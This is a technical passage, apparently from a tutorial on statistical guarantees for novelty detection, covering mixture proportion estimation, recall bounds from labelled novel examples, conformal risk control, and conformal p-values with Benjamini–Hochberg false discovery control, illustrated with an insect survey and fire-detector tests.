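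### What can replace irreducibility?

Estimation requires a stronger form of irreducibility when the clean sample is contaminated, for example because a taxonomist has mislabelled some aliens as known species. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) show in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that the two distributions must then be *mutually* irreducible, meaning that neither contains a share of the other. The contaminating shares of the two samples must also sum to less than 1. The paper's motivating case is a detector that has to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, where even laboratories struggle to collect pure samples of either.

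Zhu and colleagues describe applications where ordinary irreducibility fails. In one, the known component is gamma radiation from a caesium source and the unknown component is background radiation. The background usually covers every energy that the source emits, so standard estimators attribute some of the background to the source, just as they would attribute some aliens to the known species.

Yao and colleagues made the first attempt to deal with this in 2022. In theory, their *regrouping* method moves a small part of the unknown component into the known one, so that what remains is irreducible. In practice, it adds the 10% of mixture inputs that look most typical of the known component to the clean sample. Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this practical method always lowers the estimated nominal share. Lowering it can offset the usual error when irreducibility fails,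 but makes the method overstate α when irreducibility holds. Overstating α would protect recall but cause more false alarms. Regrouping does not guarantee that the estimate converges to α in either case.

Zhu and colleagues instead assume some knowledge of how likely an input is to be nominal, given its features. Their *subsampling* method has four steps:

1. Choose an upper bound a(x) on the probability that a mixture input x is nominal.
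2. Keep each mixture input with probability a(x) and discard it otherwise. Let c be the share kept.
3. Apply any estimator designed for irreducible mixtures to the kept inputs and the clean sample, to estimate the nominal share among the kept inputs.
4. Multiply that share by c to estimate 1 − α.

In the uniform example, eight in nine mixture inputs with scores below 1 are nominal. Suppose the owner knows this only for scores below 0.2. The owner keeps eight ninths of the mixture inputs in that range and all the inputs outside it, which leaves 98% of the sample. The lowest density ratio is now 0.8/0.98, or 81.6%, and multiplying it by 98% gives a nominal share of 80%. The method therefore recovers the true α of 20%, although the owner had no information about four fifths of the nominal range.

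This works only if the bound is exact somewhere. If the bound is too high everywhere, the method still understates α, but by no more than the original estimator would with unlimited data.

Zhu and colleagues tested four estimators on ten problems that violate irreducibility, using each estimator unmodified, with subsampling, and with regrouping. In 37 of the 40 combinations of estimator and problem, the unmodified estimator understated the unknown component's share on average. Subsampling also had the smallest average error of the three versions in 37 combinations. On the gamma-ray data, subsampling reduced the average error of one estimator, DPL, from 4.5 to 1.3 percentage points, while regrouping raised it to 11.7.

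These gains depended on extra information, which came from nuclear physics in the gamma-ray test and from a classifier trained on labelled examples of both components in several other tests. The owner of the insect survey has no labelled examples of the unknown species. A taxonomist could identify some mixture specimens in one part of the score range, but the method would then no longer rely on unlabelled data alone.

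*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with an assumption about the structure of the unknown class. In the insect survey, the assumption would be that two features, such as body length and colour, are statistically independent among aliens. Each candidate γ implies an alien distribution, and the estimator selects the γ for which the two features are uncorrelated in that distribution.

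Suppose both features average 0 among nominal specimens and 1 among aliens, the features are independent within each group, and α is 20%. The implied covariance among aliens is then

0.2/γ − 0.04/γ²,

which is −2 at γ = 10%, zero at 20% and 0.25 at 40%. This works even if aliens occur everywhere that nominal specimens do.

Hirose and colleagues compared the estimator with three others on four data sets that violate irreducibility, using 2,000 inputs per sample. It had the lowest average error on every data set, between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. However, they had resampled the features to make them independent, and the unknown class made up 30% to 80% of the mixture. On two real data sets without this resampling, average errors were between 1.8 and 5.0 points, but the researchers had used labelled data to find suitable pairs of features.

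Unlike irreducibility, the independence assumption can be partly checked without labels. Hirose and colleagues derive a test that uses only the two samples. In simulations where the features were independent, it wrongly rejected independence about 4% of the time. When the features' correlation was 0.2, it detected the dependence in 57% of runs with 500 inputs per sample and 99% with 2,000. Passing the test doesn't prove independence, and the test can miss dependence if the wrong γ happens to make the features look independent.

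The assumption also seems unlikely to hold when aliens belong to several species. If one unknown species is small and pale and another is large and dark, length and colour are dependent among aliens, even if independent within each species. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) considers mixtures with many components, but one of its theorems requires some components to be jointly irreducible, meaning that no combination of them with a negative weight is a valid distribution.

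Data from an earlier population can also help. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate a known class's share in a new population from examples of that class and unlabelled samples from both the old and the new population. They give an error bound that can be calculated for finite samples. Like Ramaswamy and colleagues, they represent distributions as points in a kernel space.

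A second mixture lets us compare alien fractions if the nominal and alien distributions stay the same. Both mixtures then lie on the line from the nominal point to the alien point, at distances from the nominal point proportional to their alien fractions. The ratio of the distances is therefore the ratio of the alien fractions, whether or not the alien distribution is irreducible. If a taxonomist found 10% aliens in last year's survey, and this year's mixture lies 1.5 times as far from the nominal point, α is now 15%. The taxonomist still has to identify specimens from one survey, and the result is wrong if the mix of unknown species changed between the surveys.

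## Bounding misses with labelled novel examples

A taxonomist who identifies survey specimens to estimate α also produces a set of labelled aliens. The owner can set the alarm threshold directly from these aliens' scores, without knowing α, collecting a clean sample or assuming irreducibility.

Suppose the taxonomist has found n aliens, and the detector raises an alarm for every input that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of them. If the next alien is exchangeable with these n, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring below all of them, by the ranking argument for calibration sets. With 19 labelled aliens, the detector misses at most 5% of future aliens on average.

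A PAC guarantee takes more labels. If the aliens are independent draws, the miss rate exceeds q only when none of the n belongs to the lowest-scoring share q of the alien population, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n. For 19 aliens and a q of 5%, this is 38%. To bring it down to δ, the owner needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q).

With δ at 5%, 59 aliens guarantee a recall of 95%, and 29 guarantee 90%.

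The labelled aliens must be a random sample of those the detector will encounter. A museum's collection of foreign species would not be such a sample, and neither would aliens found only among a detector's own alarms. If that detector catches half of all aliens, every alien found this way scores above its threshold, so a new threshold based on them would still miss the other half.

### How many specimens to identify

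If the taxonomist identifies randomly chosen specimens, rarer aliens mean more work. The last two columns give the average number of specimens needed.

| Guarantee | Aliens needed | Specimens, α = 10% | Specimens, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall on average | 19 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 90% recall with 95% confidence | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 95% recall with 95% confidence | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 99% recall with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |

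The taxonomist can simply continue until enough aliens turn up, so nobody has to know α in advance.

For 90% recall with 95% confidence, the theorem of Liu and colleagues requires 315,000 unlabelled inputs per sample at α = 10% and 34.6 million at α = 1%. Much of the gap between these figures and the number of labels needed comes from the looseness of the theorem. With only 10,000 inputs per sample, 95 of 100 synthetic runs reached a recall of 92% at α = 10% and 85% at α = 1%. Guaranteeing the same recall with labels would take 36 and 19 aliens, which means identifying about 360 and 1,900 specimens. At α = 1%, each label therefore replaces only about five unlabelled mixture inputs, although the unlabelled method has no guarantee at that sample size.

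### Allowing a few misses

Setting the threshold at the lowest of 59 alien scores is cautious. Suppose nominal and alien scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold with exactly 95% recall has a false alarm rate of 8.8%. The lowest of 59 alien scores typically catches almost 99% of aliens, but at a false alarm rate of 23%.

With more labelled aliens, the owner can ignore a few of the lowest scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a general rule for bounding the more serious of two errors with any scoring function. Applied to aliens, it puts the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores. The probability that the miss rate exceeds q is then at most

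Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

and the rule picks the largest k for which this sum is at most δ. For 95% recall with 95% confidence, 93 aliens allow the second-lowest score and 1,000 allow the 39th-lowest, which brings the false alarm rate in the example down to about 11%. (The paper's discussion swaps two minimum sample sizes. Its formula gives 29 for 90% recall with 95% confidence, and 45 for 95% recall with 90% confidence.)

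A more obvious approach is to choose the threshold that misses 5% of the labelled examples. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, and the true error rate was below 5% in only about half of them. Cross-validation did no better.

Examples used to train the scoring function cannot also set the threshold, so Tong and colleagues use half of the examples for each. When examples are rare, this leaves few to set the threshold. In data on state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. Setting the threshold with 30 of these would be enough to guarantee 90% recall with 95% confidence, but not 95% recall with the same confidence.

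### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the marginal guarantee to errors that come in degrees. Each calibration example has a loss that never exceeds B and never rises when the detector raises more alarms. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which

(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

The extra B stands in for the loss on the next example, which is unknown but cannot exceed B. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is at most the target. When the loss is 1 for a missed alien and 0 for a detected one, the algorithm counts misses. At a target of 5%, it allows no misses among 19 aliens and at most four among 99.

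The loss could also be the share of aliens missed in a whole tray of specimens. Then only the trays must be exchangeable, and specimens within a tray can be related. The guarantee applies to the average over trays, so a tray with one alien counts as much as a tray with fifty. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a similar loss, the share of a polyp's pixels that a model misses in medical images. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits.

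The share of alarms that are false can rise or fall as the threshold drops, so this algorithm does not control it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for such losses and applies them to FDR in tumour images. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that with m candidate thresholds, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most the order of √(log m / n).

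### A test on fire and smoke alarms

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied the marginal rule to two public detectors. These detectors were trained to find fire and smoke, but images containing them are used here in the same way as labelled aliens. Sandireddy randomly split 4,306 test images in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The ranges below cover both detectors and three ways of scoring an image.

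| Target miss rate | Mean miss rate | Mean false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8–9.9% | 0.5–1.5% |
| 5% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.2–3.0% |
| 1% | 0.9–1.0% | 6.7–21.9% |

By comparison, a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the standard score missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images with one detector and 8.4% with the other.

False alarms rise steeply at the strictest target because some images of small or distant fires score zero, and the detector can catch those only by raising an alarm for every image.

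The guarantee also covers fire and smoke images as a group. At the 5% target, the detectors caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of images that showed smoke alone, and higher detection rates on easier images made up the difference. In the insect survey, a detector could miss every example of an unknown species that makes up 4% of the aliens and still meet a 95% recall guarantee.

Randomly splitting one data set makes the two halves exchangeable, but images from a new camera may not be exchangeable with either half.

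### Checking only what the detector accepts

The owner of an existing detector may want to know how many of the specimens it accepts are aliens. Suppose a taxonomist identifies 300 randomly chosen accepted specimens and finds no aliens. By the same formula, the owner can be 95% confident that aliens make up less than about 1% of all accepted specimens.

This is weak evidence about recall. Detector A from the first survey example, with a recall of 18%, would pass this audit about one time in twelve, because aliens made up just 0.8% of the specimens it accepted.

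Labelling the alarms as well gives a bound on recall. Detector B caught 95 aliens and accepted 7,925 specimens. If an audit of 300 accepted specimens finds no aliens, up to about 79 could remain among those accepted, so the owner can be confident only that recall is at least 55%. To show a recall of at least 90%, the owner would have to audit about 1,900 accepted specimens and find no aliens. Detector B missed only five aliens, but an audit of that size would find at least one about three times in four, and the owner would then need a larger audit to establish 90%.

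### Updating the threshold with expert feedback

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) combines both kinds of label on a stream of inputs. In this paper, a "false positive" is an accepted alien. An expert labels every input that raises an alarm and also labels each accepted input with probability p, set to 20% in the experiments. At first, every input raises an alarm. As labels accumulate, the system raises the threshold as far as the evidence allows.

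To estimate the miss rate, the system gives more weight to aliens found by random checks. Suppose 100 aliens have arrived and the detector accepted ten of them. Random checks show the expert about two of those ten, and the system counts each as 1/p, or five, giving the correct total of ten. The published formula divides this total by the number of aliens the expert has identified, here 90 + 2 = 92. The result is 10.9%, which slightly overestimates the true rate of 10% and is the safer error.

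The system then chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate plus a margin ψ is within the target. The margin is

ψ = √((3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)]),

where N is the number of identified aliens and L is the number of candidate thresholds. If a share b of the identified aliens came from random checks, c is 1 − b + b/p².

The system chooses a new threshold at every step, so the margin has to hold for all thresholds and all times at once. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, checked after every label, would eventually fail. The labelled inputs are also dependent, because earlier thresholds determine which inputs the expert sees. Vishwakarma and colleagues handle this dependence with a bound for martingales, sequences whose expected next value equals the current one. They prove that, once enough aliens have arrived, the miss rate stays within the target at all later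 times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the nominal and alien distributions stay fixed.

They measured how long this takes on synthetic scores with a target miss rate of 5%. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| α | Inputs before the system first accepts one | Inputs until the miss rate stays within 1 point of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
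| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

In every row, the system needed about 354 aliens before it accepted anything, and the expert had to label every input until then. The 59 aliens in the earlier calculation are enough only for a threshold set once. The margin also shrinks as 1/√N, whereas the miss rate at the lowest of n scores shrinks as 1/n.

Even these results come from a version of the method that has no proof. The experiments used smaller constants than the theorem's, tuned by simulation, and set δ to 20%. With the theorem's constants and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the expert would have to identify about 17,000 aliens before the margin fell to 5%.

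The labelling also continues indefinitely. At α = 20%, the ideal threshold for these synthetic scores has a false alarm rate of 11%. The expert would have to label 28% of inputs because they triggered alarms and another 14% as random checks.

### When the aliens change

At a given threshold, the miss rate can change only if the aliens change. In one test, Vishwakarma and colleagues moved the synthetic alien scores closer to the nominal ones after 50,000 inputs. This shift raises the miss rate at the old ideal threshold from 5% to about 8%.

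An estimate based on all past aliens responds slowly to such a change, so they also tested a version that uses only a window of the most recent ones. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds the target, the system registers a change in the aliens. It can then discard its data and raise an alarm for every input until it has collected enough new labels. A smaller window detects the change sooner, but its margin stays wider, which causes more false alarms. They found that a window of 10,000 aliens was a good compromise. The miss rate can still exceed the target until the system detects the change, and the theorem does not cover this period.

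*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the labels to retrain the scoring function as well as to move the threshold. With CIFAR-10 photographs as nominal inputs and one common starting score, this increased the share of accepted nominal inputs by over 40%, while the miss rate stayed below 5%. But when the type of novel input changed, ASAT at first missed more of the new ones than the fixed-score version did, because its scoring function had been fitted too closely to the old ones.

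Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee for a variant that estimates the miss rate only from aliens labelled after the current scoring function was trained. Their experiments reuse the training aliens and apply a tuned margin, so they do not test the guaranteed version. Yamada and colleagues also assume that experts never mislabel an input.

A hospital may not be able to review every alarm. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits review to 5% of medical images, choosing those whose scores lie near the estimated boundary between nominal and alien inputs. It then adjusts the scores of later images that resemble a reviewed one. With thresholds that accept 95% of nominal images, the average miss rate on four benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. These tests used benchmark labels in place of physicians' reviews.

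CHILD does not guarantee a miss rate, and its reviewed images are not a random sample from which to estimate one. Choosing the images at random gave an average miss rate of 62.5%, about two points higher than with CHILD's own selection. That increase seems small given that the labels could then also be used to estimate the miss rate.

### Training on unlabelled deployment data

Unlabelled deployment inputs can also improve the scoring function itself. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, propose a method called SAL, which works as follows:

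1. Train a classifier on labelled nominal inputs.
2. For each input in an unlabelled mixture, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss, using the predicted class as the label. The gradient describes how the network's weights would change to fit that input better.
3. Subtract the average nominal gradient and find the direction in which the results are largest overall.
4. Treat inputs with a large component in this direction as candidate aliens.
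5. Train a detector to separate the candidates from the labelled nominal inputs.

The candidates can include many nominal inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the nominal data and images of textures as aliens, step 4 missed 30% of the aliens and selected 3.7% of the nominal inputs. If 10% of the inputs were aliens, about a third of the candidates would be nominal.

With thresholds that accept 95% of nominal images, SAL's final detector still missed only 1.9% of aliens on average across five collections. WOODS, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled mixtures, missed 7.8%, and the best detector trained only on nominal data missed 42.8%. In these tests, the aliens in each training mixture came from the same collection as the test aliens.

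Du and colleagues bound the errors in selecting candidates, with probability at least 0.9, and the gap between the final detector's loss and that of the best detector in its class, with probability at least 0.89. Both bounds require enough data relative to the number of weights in the network and contain unspecified constants. The bounds show why training on the mixture can work, but they do not give the owner a threshold with a known recall. To get one, the owner could score 59 randomly sampled aliens not used in training and set the threshold at the lowest score.

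## Conformal p-values and control of false discoveries

Unlike the guarantees on recall, a guarantee on false alarms needs only a calibration set of nominal inputs. The usual tool is the *conformal p-value*, which compares a new input's anomaly score with the n calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If seven of 99 calibration specimens score at least as high as a new specimen, its p-value is 8/100, or 0.08. A lower p-value means the specimen looks more unusual compared with known species.

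By the ranking argument for calibration sets, the p-value of an exchangeable nominal specimen is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 or any other multiple of 0.01 up to 1, so it is 0.08 or less with probability 8%. In general,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t

for every t between 0 and 1. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they do not break the inequality. The 1 in the numerator stands for the new specimen itself. Without it, a specimen that outscored all 99 would have a p-value of zero, although 1% of nominal specimens do exactly that.

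The argument works for any detector, as long as one fixed function scores both the calibration inputs and the new ones. The owner therefore has to train the detector on separate data, a requirement that later methods such as AdaDetect relax. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that some detectors in PyOD, a widely used software library, do not qualify because their scoring function is not fixed after training.

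A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the specimen has a 5% chance of being nominal. In the survey with 9,900 nominal specimens and 100 aliens, flagging every specimen with a p-value of 0.05 or less would produce about 495 false alarms. Even if all 100 aliens were flagged, about 83% of the alarms would be false.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a procedure in 1995 that uses the whole batch to choose the cut-off. For m inputs and a target FDR of β, it has four steps:

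1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value a limit of kβ/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values. If no p-value is within its limit, flag nothing.

The table applies this to ten specimens, with 99 calibration specimens and β at 20%.

| k | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
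|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | No |
| 6 | 21 | 0.22 | 0.12 | No |
| 7 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.14 | No |
| 8 | 57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | No |
| 9 | 76 | 0.77 | 0.18 | No |
| 10 | 92 | 0.93 | 0.20 | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first four specimens, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. With β at 10%, all the limits would be half as large and the procedure would flag only the first specimen.

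The limits come from bounding the average number of false alarms. If every p-value up to t raises an alarm, that average is at most mt for a batch of m inputs. At a cut-off of 0.08, ten specimens produce at most 0.8 false alarms on average, which is 20% of the four alarms. This calculation does not prove that the procedure controls the FDR, because the cut-off depends on the p-values. For independent p-values, however, the FDR is at most (1 − α)β, where α is the alien fraction of the batch.

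The procedure is therefore stricter than necessary when aliens are common. *Storey's correction* estimates the nominal share of the batch from the large p-values, most of which belong to nominal inputs. The estimate is

(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)),

and the procedure then uses β divided by this estimate as its target. In the example, with λ at 0.5, three p-values are above λ. The estimated nominal share is 80% and the target rises from 20% to 25%, although the same four specimens raise alarms. When only 1% of inputs are alien, the correction makes almost no difference.

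### Why a shared calibration set does not break the guarantee

The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new specimen gets a lower p-value than it should. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two nominal inputs is 1/(n + 2) when scores have a continuous distribution.

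With 99 calibration specimens, the correlation between p-values is only about 1%, but it can invalidate a test that combines evidence from many inputs. Fisher's combination test adds the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any aliens. The correlation inflates the variance of this sum by a factor of about 1 + m/n, where m is the size of the batch and n is the size of the calibration set. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate reports aliens in 20.5% of purely nominal batches. For one calibration set in ten, it does so more than 71% of the time. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected version of the test.

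The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs no correction, because it remains valid under this kind of dependence, called *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). A set of possible p-value lists is *increasing* if raising the values in a list never removes it from the set. An example is the set of all lists in which at least five values exceed 0.3. The p-values are PRDS if, for every nominal input and every increasing set, the probability that the list belongs to the set never falls as that input's p-value rises. Loosely, a high p-value for one nominal input never makes high p-values for other inputs less likely.

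Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the procedure still keeps the FDR at or below (1 − α)β under PRDS. This condition is usually hard to verify, but Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values satisfy it. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof for scores without ties:

1. Choose a nominal specimen X from the batch and add its score to the n calibration scores.
2. For every other specimen in the batch, count how many of these n + 1 scores are at least as high as its own.
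3. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the counts contain no information about X's rank among them. X's p-value is therefore independent of the counts.
4. To recover another specimen's p-value, subtract one from its count if X outscored it, then add one and divide by n + 1.
5. Hold the counts fixed and raise X's p-value. X now outscores fewer specimens, so step 4 subtracts one less often. The other p-values rise or stay the same, and none of them falls.

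Bates and colleagues also prove that Storey's correction preserves FDR control for conformal p-values, although it does not do so for PRDS p-values in general.

The theorem requires the nominal test inputs to be independent of each other and of the calibration data, whereas a single p-value needed only exchangeability. Aliens may depend on one another, so the theorem still holds when a swarm of one unknown species appears. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that weighting the calibration scores to correct for drift can break the PRDS property.

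### Guarantees for one particular calibration set

This FDR bound is marginal, so a laboratory that uses one calibration set for years may have a long-run FDR above the target.

Bates and colleagues therefore construct *calibration-conditional* p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, these satisfy

P(p ≤ t, given the calibration set) ≤ t for all t at once.

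The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets its cut-off from the data, so a PAC bound here has to hold at every cut-off that could result. A bound for one threshold, like the one for the owner of 99 specimens, would not be enough.

If the alarm threshold is the i-th highest of n calibration scores, the actual false alarm rate has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is true for any detector whose scores have a continuous distribution. Bates and colleagues choose increasing limits b_1, …, b_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest random number is at most b_i for every i. They then replace each p-value i/(n + 1) with b_i.

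Massart's inequality, which Liu and colleagues used for their recall theorem, gives one valid set of limits. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ at 10%, it adds about 0.039 to every p-value. (Bates and colleagues write that the smallest p-value would then exceed 0.1, but their formula gives about 0.04.) An addition this large would leave few alarms, because the procedure flags only inputs with small p-values.

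A generalised version of Simes' inequality allows much smaller changes at the low end. Its first limit is

b_1 = 1 − δ^(2/n),

so the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.038. The disadvantage is that moderate p-values remain inflated however large the calibration set is. A test of a single input at the 5% level would have an actual false alarm rate of at most about 3.75%. Bates and colleagues also offer a Monte Carlo version, which uses simulated random numbers to find tighter limits for moderate p-values. Its cost for a single test fades as the calibration set grows.

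Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of different nominal inputs are independent, so the original theorem of Benjamini and Hochberg applies. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the FDR given that set is at most β.

The same limits bound a detector's false alarm rate at every threshold simultaneously. If j of the n calibration scores exceed a threshold, the false alarm rate there is at most b_(j+1). For example, if 24 of 1,000 calibration specimens score above the threshold, the owner can be 90% confident that the rate is at most 3.8%. The bound would be about 3.1% for a threshold fixed in advance, but the higher bound lets the owner examine all the thresholds before choosing one.

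### How much recall the stronger guarantee costs

Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of p-value on seven public data sets, using Isolation Forest scores. They repeatedly split the nominal inputs into training, calibration and test sets, with at most 2,000 inputs for calibration. For each split, they drew 100 test batches containing 10% aliens. They set the target FDR to 20% and δ to 10%, and used Storey's correction and the Monte Carlo limits.

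In the table, "marginal" means the ordinary conformal p-values and "conditional" means the adjusted ones. The 90th percentile is the FDR that one split in ten exceeded.

| Data set | Mean FDR, marginal | 90th percentile of FDR, marginal | 90th percentile of FDR, conditional | Mean recall, marginal | Mean recall, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
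| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The marginal p-values kept the average FDR close to or below the target on every data set. But on six of the seven, at least one split in ten had an FDR of more than 22%. The conditional p-values lowered the 90th percentile of the FDR across splits to about 20% or less.

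The loss of recall ranged from almost nothing on Shuttle to more than three quarters on Digits. It varies because the adjustment increases the smallest p-values by the largest factor. On Shuttle, the detector finds nearly all the aliens, so the procedure raises many alarms and its cut-off lies among larger p-values, which the adjustment changes less. With a weaker detector, an alarm depends on a few very small p-values, so being confident about one calibration set means losing much of the recall.

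Hennhöfer and colleagues obtained a similar result in a demonstration on Shuttle with 1,000 calibration inputs and the same target. 18% of the alarms were false and recall was 99%.

Aliens that arrive together are easier to detect as a group. In another experiment, Bates and colleagues combined the p-values in groups of inputs with Fisher's test and controlled the FDR over groups. They modelled the experiment on a simulation with groups of ten, in which 10% of groups contained aliens and half the inputs in those groups were alien. At a target FDR of 10%, the method identified 96.8% of the contaminated groups on Digits and 59.9% on Mammography with marginal p-values, and 81.4% and 33.4% with conditional p-values. It doesn't identify which inputs in a group are alien, so a taxonomist would still have to search each flagged tray.

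### How calibration size limits detection

A conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however strange the input. Bates and colleagues describe this as a possible limitation of a method that assumes so little about the data, especially when aliens are few but very distinctive.

The lower limit on p-values matters most in large batches. With 999 calibration specimens, a survey of 10,000 specimens and a target β of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, while the threshold for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.1/10,000, or k/100,000. This threshold first reaches 0.001 at k = 100, so the procedure raises either at least 100 alarms or none.

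The easiest way to reach 100 is for 100 specimens to outscore every calibration specimen. Otherwise, at least 200 must have p-values of 0.002 or less, or at least 300 must have p-values of 0.003 or less, and so on. If only 100 specimens are alien, these alternatives are very unlikely, because raising the p-value threshold by 0.001 adds only about ten nominal specimens.

About ten of the 9,900 nominal specimens will outscore all 999 calibration specimens by chance, so roughly 90 aliens must also outscore them before the procedure raises any alarm. Suppose exactly 90 of the 100 aliens do, and the other ten look ordinary. The procedure then raises alarms only if at least ten nominal specimens also outscore the calibration set, which happens about 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, it flags none of the 90 high-scoring aliens.

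The number of nominal specimens above the highest calibration score also varies widely. For about one calibration set in twenty, it is 30 or more. With 90 aliens, at least a quarter of the alarms would then be false.

In general, the smallest possible number of alarms is

m / (β(n + 1)),

rounded up to a whole number. With 9,999 calibration specimens it falls to 10. Before the procedure could flag one specimen alone, the owner would need 99,999. The conditional p-values make the problem worse. With 999 calibration specimens and δ at 10%, the Simes version needs about 460 alarms, so a survey with 100 aliens would almost never produce any.

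Splitting the survey into 100 batches of 100 specimens also lowers the minimum to one alarm per batch, but it weakens the guarantee. The FDR is at most 10% within each batch but can be higher in the combined list of alarms. About ten false alarms will occur across all the batches, so if the detector catches only 20 aliens, about a third of the combined alarms are false.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe two other ways to obtain smaller p-values. Resampling methods such as cross-validation use the same nominal inputs for training and calibration, but in general they lack the exact guarantee that a separate calibration set provides. Fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores allows arbitrarily small p-values, but the FDR guarantee no longer holds for finite samples. As with the Weibull fits of OpenMax, the accuracy of these p-values depends on how well the curve describes scores more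 extreme than any in the data.

### A useless detector can still satisfy the guarantee

The theorem assumes nothing about the distribution of aliens, so it also covers a detector that cannot tell them from nominal inputs. On ALOI, the detector found essentially no aliens, but its average FDR was 2.5%, well within the target of 20%.

A detector that assigns scores at random shows how this happens. If 1% of the batch is alien, then whenever the detector raises any alarms, 99% of them are false on average. A batch without alarms contributes zero to the FDR, so the FDR equals 99% times the probability of at least one alarm. Since the theorem bounds the FDR by 99% of β, that probability is at most β. With β set to 10%, the detector raises no alarms in at least nine batches out of ten, and nearly all its alarms in the remaining batches are false.

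Bounding the false alarm rate does not bound the miss rate either. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, compared detectors with thresholds at which 5% of nominal test images raised an alarm. When the nominal images were CIFAR-10 photographs, recall ranged from 4.3% for one detector on ImageNet photographs to 99.3% for another on images of house numbers. The second detector caught only 54.3% of images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs in other classes.

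### When is FDR the right target?

FDR control suits an owner whose main burden is examining alarms, like the bank that reviews flagged transactions. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that too many false alarms can also make people stop trusting a system. A taxonomist with time for 100 specimens would rather receive 90 aliens and ten known insects than a random 100 of the 595 alarms from the 5% rule, because only about 17 of those 100 would be alien. Missing some aliens may matter little if the aim is to find examples of new species to add to the training set.

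The same target is a poor choice when a single miss is serious. Suppose the survey is meant to give early warning of an invasive species, and one specimen arrives among 9,999 nominal insects and outscores all 999 calibration specimens. Raising an alarm for every p-value of 0.001 would catch it, along with about ten nominal insects, and the taxonomist could quickly check all eleven. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with β at 10% would almost certainly flag nothing, because ten false alarms out of eleven is far above the target. Rare aliens therefore need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, even when missing one would be very serious. A fixed bound on the false alarm rate is more useful here, though it does not guarantee that the specimen's score will be high enough.

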